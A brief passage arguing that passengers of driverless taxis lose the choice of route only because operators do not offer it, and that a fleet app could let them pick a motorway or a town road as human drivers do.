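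A passenger in a driverless taxi has to give up steering if she wants to read or sleep, but she loses the choice of road only because the operator doesn't offer it. Human taxi drivers have always let passengers choose between a motorway and a town road, and a fleet operator could add that choice to the app.
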